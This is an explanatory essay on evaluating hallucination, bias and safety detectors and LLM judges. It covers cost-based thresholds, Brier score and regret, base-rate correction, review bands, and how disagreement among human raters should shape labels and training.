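An evaluator who publishes a detector may not know what its users' mistakes will cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should then judge detectors by the cost of the decisions they lead to, across the thresholds that users might choose. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, which makes *c* the best threshold for calibrated scores. Regret is the expected cost of the mistakes:

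regret = *c* × share of outputs wrongly flagged + (1 − *c*) × share of outputs missed.

The hospital's *c* is 0.1. Its regret is 0.045 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.125 with a threshold of 0.5. When *c* is 0.5, regret is half the error rate, so accuracy measures regret only for users for whom the two kinds of error are equally bad.

#### The Brier score as average regret

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and truth, covers every cost ratio at once. Take a hallucinated answer with a score of *s*. Users whose threshold *c* is above *s* miss it, and each pays 1 − *c*. Adding up these costs over all thresholds from *s* to 1 gives (1 − *s*)² ÷ 2. For a sound answer, users whose threshold is below *s* raise a false alarm and pay *c*, which adds up to *s*² ÷ 2. Each result is half the squared error, so

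Brier score = 2 × average regret over all *c* from 0 to 1.

(Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state the result, although their proof includes it. It makes no difference to which detector comes out ahead.)

This shows which users are worse off when a score is discarded. In the earlier example, replacing probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 with their average of 0.75 raised the Brier score by 0.04. Average regret therefore rises by 0.02, and the whole increase comes from users whose thresholds lie between 0.55 and 0.95. A user with a threshold of 0.6 would mistakenly flag the 0.55 answers, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would mistakenly pass the 0.95 answers. The hospital, with its threshold of 0.1, is unaffected because it flags all of these answers either way.

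#### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures each one used. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or similar measures. The team checked only a handful of papers by hand, but a second reading by a stronger model confirmed the pattern. Many of these papers compare algorithms without a particular user in mind, so the survey does not show that anyone deployed a bad threshold.

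When a fixed quota limits the number of flags, the detector only needs to rank answers well. If the pharmacist can check only 50 answers a day, the hospital should send the 50 with the highest scores, whatever threshold that implies. Without a quota, AUROC is an odd measure because, for calibrated scores, it amounts to averaging regret with the detector's own scores used as the thresholds. A detector that gives many scores near 0.9 is therefore judged mostly on users with thresholds near 0.9, even if no such users exist.

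#### Thresholds that nobody would choose

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) object that an average over every threshold includes many that no sensible doctor would use. They imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed, but is cured by a mild treatment. A doctor might treat anyone with a risk above 5%, which implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

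They prefer net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains for doctors. For a threshold *t*, it is

net benefit = true positives ÷ all patients − (false positives ÷ all patients) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

At a threshold of 5%, 19 false positives cancel out one true positive. The table compares two tests against a policy of treating everyone. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who correctly test negative. A higher net benefit is better, as are lower values in the two Brier columns.

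| Option | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score | Brier score, 5% to 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.169 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.098 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.158 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The specific test has a better Brier score than the sensitive test, even though it misses half of the fatal cases and is worse for these patients than treating everyone. It still scores better after each result is replaced with the probability of disease it implies, with 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better).

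Flores and colleagues accept that implausible thresholds should not count, so they average only over a range from *a* to *b* that users consider plausible (last column). The evaluator raises every score below *a* to *a*, lowers every score above *b* to *b*, and calculates the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides by *b* − *a*. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores best. Treating everyone does well at 5% but comes last overall because its net benefit falls to zero at 20%.

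The range of thresholds can change which model an evaluator chooses. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer must be to justify preventive tamoxifen, and common thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one risk model to work well around 2%. That model had the worst Brier score of four, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the lowest average regret within the disputed range.

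This answers the objection as long as someone can name a plausible range of thresholds. If the threshold is already known, net benefit at that threshold is enough. Both approaches need probabilities, so an evaluator may first have to recalibrate a judge's raw scores. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends reporting the Brier score alongside a measure such as net benefit. It also advises against comparing Brier scores across populations, because the score depends on how common the outcome is.

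### When the base rate changes

Developers often calibrate detectors on test sets in which half the outputs have the property, although the property may be rare in ordinary use. Elkan shows how to correct the probabilities. With odds defined as *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), his result can be written as

new odds = old odds × (odds of new base rate ÷ odds of old base rate).

A score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50% both have odds of 1 to 1, and a base rate of 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The new odds are therefore 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05.

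| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Probability at a 20% base rate | Probability at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The hospital's costs have not changed, so it should still flag answers with a true probability of hallucination above 0.1. At a 5% base rate, those are the answers with an uncorrected score above 0.68. If it kept the threshold at an uncorrected 0.1, it would flag answers with as little as a 0.6% chance of being hallucinated and send them to the pharmacist.

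The correction needs an estimate of the new base rate, which the hospital can get by labelling a random sample of answers. It also assumes that only the base rate has changed, so hallucinated and sound answers each have the same distribution of scores as before. A new chatbot that hallucinates less often but more subtly would violate that assumption.

Flagging a fixed share of outputs does not avoid the problem. *DECK* (2026), a study of hallucination types, includes a case in which 93% of a small model's answers were hallucinated. A rule that flagged half of the answers had to miss at least 43 hallucinations in every 100 answers.

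### Rankings transfer better than thresholds

A detector may also give higher or lower scores on a new subject for reasons unrelated to the base rate. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured this with a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to judge whether a case breaks a rule. They set up the detector and its threshold on cases from one of 20 domains, such as data protection or health privacy, and tested it on another, for all 380 ordered pairs.

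| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average |
| False positive rate with a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% at the median, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| Expected calibration error | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| Accuracy with a threshold midway between the classes | 90.3% | 88.0% on average, 55.6% in the worst cases |

The detector ranked cases almost as well in a new domain, but the same threshold could produce very different results. An operator who expected 50 false alarms per 1,000 compliant cases would get 70 at the median and at least 260 in the worst 5% of pairs. Average accuracy fell by only about two points, so an evaluator looking only at that average would have missed the problem.

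The odds formula would not have helped, because the false positive rate depends on how compliant cases score, not on how common they are. The operator would have to label some cases from the new domain and choose a new threshold, which requires the scores. Sadhu and colleagues used a simple detector on a small model, and the effect may be larger or smaller for LLM judges.

Their result concerns how one detector ranks cases. When several detectors are compared, the best one for one model may not be the best for another. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four hallucination detectors on two small models, and the detector that did worst on one model did best on the other.

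#### How much the exact threshold matters

If a detector separates the two groups widely, a misplaced threshold does little harm. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests detection on an easy and a hard kind of hallucination. On the easy kind, the detector still caught more than 83% of hallucinations and cleared more than 96% of correct answers when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The hard kind looks much like correct answers in the model's internal activations. On that kind, the same change cut the share of hallucinations caught from 69.7% to 43.3% and raised the share of correct answers cleared from 58.3% to 77.1%.

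The detector would not be useful to the hospital on the hard kind at either threshold. If half of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the threshold of 0.1 would cost the hospital about 1,570 units and the threshold of 0.9 even more, while checking every answer would cost 500.

### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Evaluators who do not know how serious a wrong pass is compared with a wrong fail often try many thresholds on labelled outputs and keep the one that performs best. If they then report its performance on those same outputs, the result is better than the threshold would achieve on new ones.

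Suppose, for example, that a judge's scores are random and an evaluator has four labelled answers, two hallucinated and two sound. When the answers are sorted by score, their labels can fall in six equally likely orders. The best threshold gets all four answers right in one order, three answers right in three orders, and two answers right in the other two orders. Its average accuracy on these answers is 71%, although the judge would get only 50% right on new answers.

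In a letter to a journal, *Categorising continuous variables*, the statistician Douglas Altman (1991) criticised cancer researchers who had tried every possible cut-off on a tumour measurement and kept the ones that best separated patients by outcome. He warned that this overstates how well the measurement predicts survival and makes the *P* value invalid, so a useless measurement can look significant. Different teams will also find different "optimal" cut-offs by chance, which makes their results hard to compare. He advised choosing cut-offs before examining the data, and preferred three or more groups to two.

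The bias shrinks as the sample grows. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured it by drawing samples from a large database and finding the best cut-off in each.

| Participants in the sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

Specificity stayed within about one point of the true figure. Many chatbot evaluations use only 100 or 200 labelled outputs, so evaluators should expect a bias large enough to matter. They can avoid it by setting the threshold according to how harmful each type of error is, or by tuning the threshold on one set of outputs and reporting results on another.

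A threshold tuned on separate data can still be tuned for a poor goal. The *DelusionEval* thresholds, for example, maximise precision, which does not account for delusional replies that were missed. The resulting flags can be trustworthy even when the total leaves out many such replies.

### Combining several flags

Many teams release an output only if it passes separate checks for bias, adherence, relevance and hallucination. If each check passes 95% of outputs and the checks are independent, the share that passes all four is

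0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81.

With ten such checks, 60% of outputs would pass them all. For 95% of outputs to pass all four checks, each check would have to pass about 98.7%.

Real checks are seldom independent. If the same 5% of outputs failed all four checks, 95% would pass overall, and if no output failed more than one, 80% would. Each check would still have a 95% pass rate, so a dashboard that shows only those rates can't show how many outputs pass everything. To count them, the team has to keep the four flags for each output together.

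Whether the lower pass rate is a problem depends on why outputs fail. If all the failures are false alarms, the four checks withhold 19% of sound outputs. But combining checks also catches more faults. If four independent checks for the same fault each catch 60% of cases, together they catch 97%.

Separate thresholds can also let through an output that looks doubtful on every check. Suppose an answer has a 9% chance of each of four independent faults, and the hospital flags anything above 10%. The answer passes every check, but its chance of having at least one fault is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%. If releasing an answer with any of these faults is as bad as nine false alarms, the hospital should hold the answer back. It can see this by combining the four probabilities before applying a threshold, but not from the four pass results alone.

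### Sending doubtful cases to review

The hospital could use three choices instead of two. It could release answers with low scores, block answers with high scores, and have the pharmacist check only those in between. Machine learning researchers call this a reject option because the detector does not classify the answers in between.

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 whichever way it goes, and a review costs *c*. The automatic decision has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is wrong, so review is worthwhile when that chance is greater than *c*. As *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) puts the rule, the system should decline when the probability of the likeliest label is below 1 − *c*. With two labels, this creates a band:

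- pass the output if *p* is below *c*;
- send it to review if *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*;
- flag it if *p* is above 1 − *c*.

The band exists only if *c* is less than half the cost of a mistake. Without review, the flag for an output with a score of 0.5 would be wrong half the time, so a more expensive review would not be worthwhile even for that output.

If misses and false alarms have different costs, the review band is not centred on 0.5. With a review cost of *R*, releasing an answer has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when *pM* is below *R*, and blocking it does when (1 − *p*)*F* is below *R*. The band therefore runs from *R* ÷ *M* to 1 − *R* ÷ *F*, and it exists only if *R* is less than *FM* ÷ (*F* + *M*). For the hospital, where *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.9 false alarms. If it costs 0.5, the pharmacist should review answers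 that score between 0.06 and 0.5. For the 1,000 answers with evenly spread scores, this takes 444 reviews and lowers the total cost from 450 to 361, assuming that the pharmacist is always right.

A wider band leaves fewer mistakes but takes more of the pharmacist's time. Evaluators can show this trade-off by plotting the error rate among automatic decisions against the share of outputs sent to review.

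Once the costs are fixed, a log with only three values is enough to support this decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a review cost of 0.2, in which probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The exact scores matter again if the pharmacist's time becomes more expensive and the hospital wants a narrower band.

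A band based on probability does not catch every doubtful case. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly have either label, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A judge calibrated on English answers might give a confident 0.02 to an answer in a language it handles badly. That score is far outside the band, so the hospital would need a separate check for unfamiliar outputs.

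Review also works best when the reviewer can find out the right answer, as when a pharmacist looks up a dose. If a reply about immigration scores 0.5 for bias because half of all readers would call it biased, a reviewer can only add another opinion.

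## When human raters disagree about the right label

Suppose ten people read every answer a chatbot gives about immigration, and four of them call each answer biased. An evaluator who records the majority's verdict will report that 0% of the answers are biased, while one who averages the ratings will report 40%. If two of the other six raters also called each answer biased, the majority figure would rise from 0% to 100%, and the average from 40% to 60%.

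Majority voting gives each output the label that most raters chose, which amounts to setting a threshold at half the raters. Votes of 6 to 4 and 10 to 0 therefore produce the same label. A team that wanted to rewrite its most biased answers first could not identify them from a log of majority flags. The log also would not show that a rewrite had reduced the objections to an answer from ten to six.

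### What more raters add

Majority voting makes sense when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time and the majority of five about 94%. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts majority voting for questions that people largely agree on, such as whether a picture contains a bird.

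On a contested question, adding raters only makes the larger group more likely to win the vote. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call each answer biased, and the evaluator picks a random panel for each answer. The larger the panels are, the more often the majority will label an answer "not biased".

| Raters per answer | Answers that the majority calls biased | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
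| 3 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 40% |

The majority figure falls from 35% to 2% although neither the answers nor people's opinions have changed. Two teams with panels of different sizes could report very different rates of bias for the same chatbot. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation.

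### Disagreement as error

Statisticians had a more refined method than majority voting long before language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a way to combine several observers' entries in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It can start from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimate error rates by comparing each observer's entries with them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

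Suppose three raters check an answer for hallucination, and the method has estimated that they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first says that the answer is hallucinated and the other two say that it is sound. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance of these three verdicts is

- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is hallucinated;
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is sound.

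The odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is hallucinated, a probability of 80%, although the majority called it sound. An evaluator who keeps the 80% also records how doubtful the case is.

The method assumes that every item has one true answer and that anyone who gives a different one is mistaken. That is reasonable for an invented drug dose, but less so for the "Cheesehead" example, in which a Dutch rater may recognise a slur that most Americans take as a friendly nickname. If the panel is mostly American, the method will probably treat the Dutch rater's flags as errors and give them less weight.

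### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the assumption of a single correct label. They argued that the spread of labels across a crowd is itself useful because it represents the range of reasonable interpretations. They went much further, claiming that outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and is most closely related to agreement. A wrong dose is still wrong if nine out of ten raters miss it, so an evaluator doesn't need to accept that claim, but a spread of opinions about whether a joke is offensive can still be worth recording.

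*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, tests whether such spreads are more than noise in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Tools that check for hallucination claim by claim perform much the same task on a claim and its source, so the result bears directly on hallucination flags.

The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. For example, if the first sentence says a woman is on a beach, "she is outside" should be rated definitely true, but "her hair is brown" belongs in the middle because the first sentence gives no information about her hair. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few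 usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also adjusted for differences in how people used the slider.

They then held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single peak, as we would expect if all the raters were aiming at the same answer and missing it by varying amounts. The other could have several peaks. For most pairs the second model did no better, but where the two differed, it usually predicted the held-back ratings better, which means that the same camps reappeared in those ratings. Disagreements also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or changed the amount of context. Plank puts the share of pairs with plausible variation at 20% or more.

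Disagreement among raters is a problem for averages as well as for flags. If half of the raters put the slider near one end and half near the other, the average lands in the middle, which means "nothing follows either way", a view hardly any of them held. An evaluator has to keep the whole distribution of ratings to record what the raters thought.

Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that only one view can be right, and she reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Researchers who see this variation as a problem either combine the labels into one or drop the items on which raters disagree. Plank objects that dropping items wastes data and can make the resulting classifiers worse. It can also make a system under evaluation look better than it is. If a chatbot's biased answers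 are mostly subtle ones that divide raters, removing the contested answers removes most of the evidence of bias.

### When the verdict depends on who is asked

Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study how judgements of chatbot safety vary between people. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, from a range of ages and ethnic groups, and had each one judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After they removed 19 raters for low-quality work, 36,400 ratings remained, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

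Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than raters of other ethnicities. When agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed with each other significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. Because the group with the most agreement differs between the two measures, the safest conclusion is that patterns of agreement vary between groups. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic characteristics influenced the ratings more than others.

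If groups differ in what they consider unsafe, the make-up of a panel can decide the flag. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would call a reply unsafe. A panel with 60% of its members from the first group will vote "unsafe" by 54% to 46% on average. If only 40% come from the first group, those figures swap and the reply passes. To work out the result for a different mix, an evaluator needs a record of the votes and the raters' groups, not just the flag.

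Experts and the public can also disagree. A trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the label. This label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse, so the experts' rate of unsafe conversations was 26 percentage points higher. The experts may have spotted dangers that ordinary people missed, or they may have applied company policies more strictly than users would want. A safety rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whose labels it is based on.

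Combining each rater's answers into one verdict can also hide disagreement. In the DICES dataset, each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Two raters could therefore give the same verdict even if one objected to a stereotype and the other to a false claim. DICES includes the individual answers, so researchers can tell these cases apart.

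### Forced choice and response sets

Even a log of every vote doesn't show when a rater thought either label was reasonable but had to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it "rating indeterminacy" when more than one label is reasonable under the instructions. Ambiguous or vague instructions are a common cause.

Most evaluators use forced choice, in which each rater must select exactly one label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, in which the rater marks every label they find reasonable. For a yes/no question, the response set can be only yes, only no, or both. Forced choice can't record "both", so a rater who finds both labels reasonable has to pick one.

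Suppose a team asks whether a reply is toxic. Of its raters, 20% find only "yes" reasonable, 50% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the share of "yes" votes is

20% + ½ × 30% = 35%.

With response sets, 50% of raters (the 20% and the 30%) would mark "yes" as reasonable, and 80% would mark "no". If a filter hides replies when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, it would hide this one using the response sets but show it using the forced choices.

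The 35% also depends on how people answer when they find both labels reasonable. With no change in their opinions of the reply, the share would be 50% if they all answered "yes" to be safe, and 20% if they all answered "no" to give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt.

#### Why the votes cannot reveal the response sets

The general formula is

share voting yes = share who find only yes reasonable + *f* × share who find both reasonable,

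where *f* is the fraction of people in the "both" group who vote yes. The evaluator knows only the number on the left. Many combinations on the right produce it:

| Only yes | Only no | Both | *f* | Vote yes | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 35% | 65% | 0% | – | 35% | 35% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 35% | 80% |

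A vote of 35% therefore fits both a firmly divided public and one in which most people would accept either label. Adding raters would not show which is true, because it would only measure the 35% more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that whenever a task has fewer options than possible response sets, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same votes.

#### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

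Evaluators often choose an LLM judge by checking how well its verdicts match human votes. This can go wrong if people and judges settle unclear cases differently. Here are the human raters from the example and two imaginary judges that each rate the reply many times.

| Rater | Only yes | Only no | Both | Vote yes | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
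| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Judge A marks the same labels as reasonable as people do, but always votes "no" when both are reasonable. Judge B never marks both labels as reasonable, but its votes happen to match the human votes. A standard comparison of votes favours Judge B. But if the filter uses response sets, meaning all the labels a rater considers reasonable, only Judge A will make the same decision as people.

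Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They prompted each judge to rate the items both by forced choice and with response sets, ten times each. They then picked the best judge according to each of many measures of agreement with people, and checked how well it did at content filtering and prevalence estimation. Judges picked by standard agreement with forced-choice votes performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

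The researchers simulated the human response sets in this experiment because the datasets contained only forced choices. They represented the missing information with a parameter, β, the probability that someone who voted against a label such as "toxic" would also have found it reasonable. In the example above, 65 of every 100 people vote "no", and 15 of those 65 would also have accepted "yes", so β is 15 ÷ 65, or about 0.23. The researchers tried values of β across the range they had measured for the LLM judges, which had answered in both formats.

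Judges resolve their doubts differently. On the fluency of summaries, measured β ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. The 31% is a worst case, however, and how large the problem is for real human raters depends on a β that the experiment did not measure. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distributions of votes, did nearly as well as response sets. Measures that compare only the winning labels did worse even when β was small. On some tasks, the judge with the highest forced-choice agreement also performed best on the job.

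#### "Maybe" and paired ratings

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The three options then match the three possible response sets, so each vote records the rater's full response set. Without that instruction, "maybe" would be as hard to interpret as a 3 out of 5. The "unsure" option in DICES is similarly hard to interpret, and so less informative, because a rater can be quite sure that both labels are reasonable.

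A team that already has thousands of forced-choice votes does not have to start again. It can ask for both formats on a small sample, estimate β, and correct the rest:

share who find yes reasonable = share voting yes + β × share voting no.

In the example, this gives 0.35 + 0.23 × 0.65, or about 0.50, which matches the true figure. In the experiment, choosing judges with a sample of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as choosing them with complete response sets, although these pairs were simulated too.

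The correction assumes β is the same for every item in a task. But hardly anyone who votes "no" on a polite weather report would also accept "toxic" as a label, while many who vote "no" on a sarcastic insult might. A single β would then overstate the doubt about the weather report and understate it about the insult. A single β can still give a sensible average, but the team should not rely on it to decide borderline cases. Response sets also take raters more effort, which can make each rating more expensive.

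### Carelessness and poor instructions

Some disagreement is not worth preserving. The DICES team removed 19 raters, about 15% of those it recruited, including some who had rushed or given every conversation the same label. If 15% of a panel answered "safe" or "unsafe" at random, 7% or 8% of the ratings for a plainly harmless conversation would be "unsafe", so a soft label of 0.08 may reflect only inattention. Larger minorities are harder to explain by inattention, since 80% of the panel would have to guess at random to produce a 40% minority on such a conversation.

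Poor instructions can easily produce a 40% minority among raters. If the guidelines don't say whether a true statement missing from the source counts as a hallucination, raters will disagree, and one more sentence in the guidelines would resolve the disagreement. Fixing the instructions is more useful than carefully recording that disagreement.

Removing bad raters can also remove sincere raters with unusual views. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski excluded 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, a test that a sincere rater could fail. The DICES team checked how quickly people worked and whether they always gave the same answer, which does not penalise anyone for disagreeing with the majority. Even so, Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise.

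#### Separating error from interpretation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to do this. They treat a label as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire, and distinguish four reasons why it may differ from the shared reading of an item:

- The item is hard for everyone. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for example, it is unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk.
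- The rater has a general tendency, such as missing sarcasm.
- The rater has a passing lapse, perhaps from tiredness.
- The rater has a stable interpretation of this item that differs from other people's.

Researchers can help separate differences of opinion from mistakes by asking raters to review their own labels later. A rater who rejects their earlier label probably made a mistake, while one who stands by it probably meant it.

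Chew and colleagues used a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The researchers then analysed errors under two definitions. The first two rows of the table give the standard deviation of the tendency to make errors, on the log-odds scale.

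| | Error means departing from the consensus | Error means later rejecting one's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Variation between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of an error on ambiguous items, compared with others | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |

When errors were judged against the consensus, they depended mostly on the item, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. In the right-hand column, people were *less* likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, so they still agreed with many of the labels that a majority vote would count as mistakes.

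The researchers also examined which annotators accepted whose labels. If one shared truth explains the data, acceptance should depend mainly on the item, because some items confuse everyone. If annotators have their own stable interpretations, acceptance should depend more on the annotators, and certain pairs should consistently accept each other's reasoning. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the annotator judging the label, 0.23 for pairs of annotators and 0.02 for the annotator who wrote the label.

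Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this dataset better than a single truth does, but the figures look more mixed. Items accounted for nearly as much variance as judges did, and far more than pairs did. A large variance between judges may also mean only that some people are harder to convince. With just four annotators, any estimate of how much people differ is rough. The researchers caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training, so the analysis is evidence of different interpretations but not proof.

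Their practical advice is sound even if this result is uncertain. An evaluator should clarify the items and improve the instructions if disagreement comes mostly from the items, but keep the distribution of labels if it comes mostly from stable differences between people. To tell which is the main source, the evaluator needs a record of who gave which label to which item, which a log of majority flags does not contain.

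### Training and testing models on the split

Developers who train a classifier to detect bias or toxicity face the same choice between a majority label and the full vote. In soft-label training, the target for each item is the distribution of the raters' labels. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and the classifier gives it a probability of *q*, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

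−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

If 60% of raters give a comment the same label and a classifier assigns that label probability *q*, the cross-entropy loss against the raters' split is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *q* is 0.6. With the majority label as the target, the loss is −log *q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the classifier towards certainty about a comment that divided the raters.

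In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues compared the two methods on sentence pairs with 100 raters each, requests that about seven people had rated for politeness, and hard-to-classify photographs with about 50 raters each. They trained small classifiers on top of existing models and repeated each experiment ten times. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the raters' distribution, and is 0 for a perfect match.

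| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on the sentence pairs but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. They brought the predictions closer to the raters' distribution on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but the reductions calculated from the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

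The uncertainty of the classifiers trained on soft labels also matched the raters' uncertainty more closely, with a correlation 61% stronger on average across the datasets. On the sentence pairs, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. On the politeness data, seven raters per item were enough for some improvement, which is encouraging for teams with modest budgets. The study did not test whether the benefit extends to training large language models.

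Testing a classifier against majority labels doesn't measure how well it matches a split vote. Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their methods against a single correct label. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, had people answer five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts connected with a state election in Saxony. Raters mostly agreed about whether a post was political or concerned Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority on those two questions. Raters disagreed more about whether a post was intolerant and about two kinds of entertainment value. For these questions, the researchers compared the share of a model's five runs that produced a yes with the share of people who answered yes.

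The table gives results for two model sizes from each of two families. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. For the Brier score, lower is better.

| Model | Is it about Saxony? (F1) | Is it intolerant? (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The smaller Qwen model was far worse than the larger one at recognising posts about Saxony but closer to the human split on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which helps when people agree but hurts when they disagree. The larger Qwen model did better on both entertainment questions, so the reversal was not general. All four models are also now old. But a moderation team choosing between the Qwen models by their scores on the uncontested questions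 would have picked the one that matched people less closely on intolerance, the question that matters most for moderation.

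## Estimating rates and comparing systems from flags

Many people who use an evaluation read only the overall results, such as that a chatbot hallucinated in 12% of its answers, or that a new version passed more often than the old one. Averaging over many outputs cancels some errors in the flags but not others. Detecting the same change also takes more flags than scores.

### How many more outputs flags require

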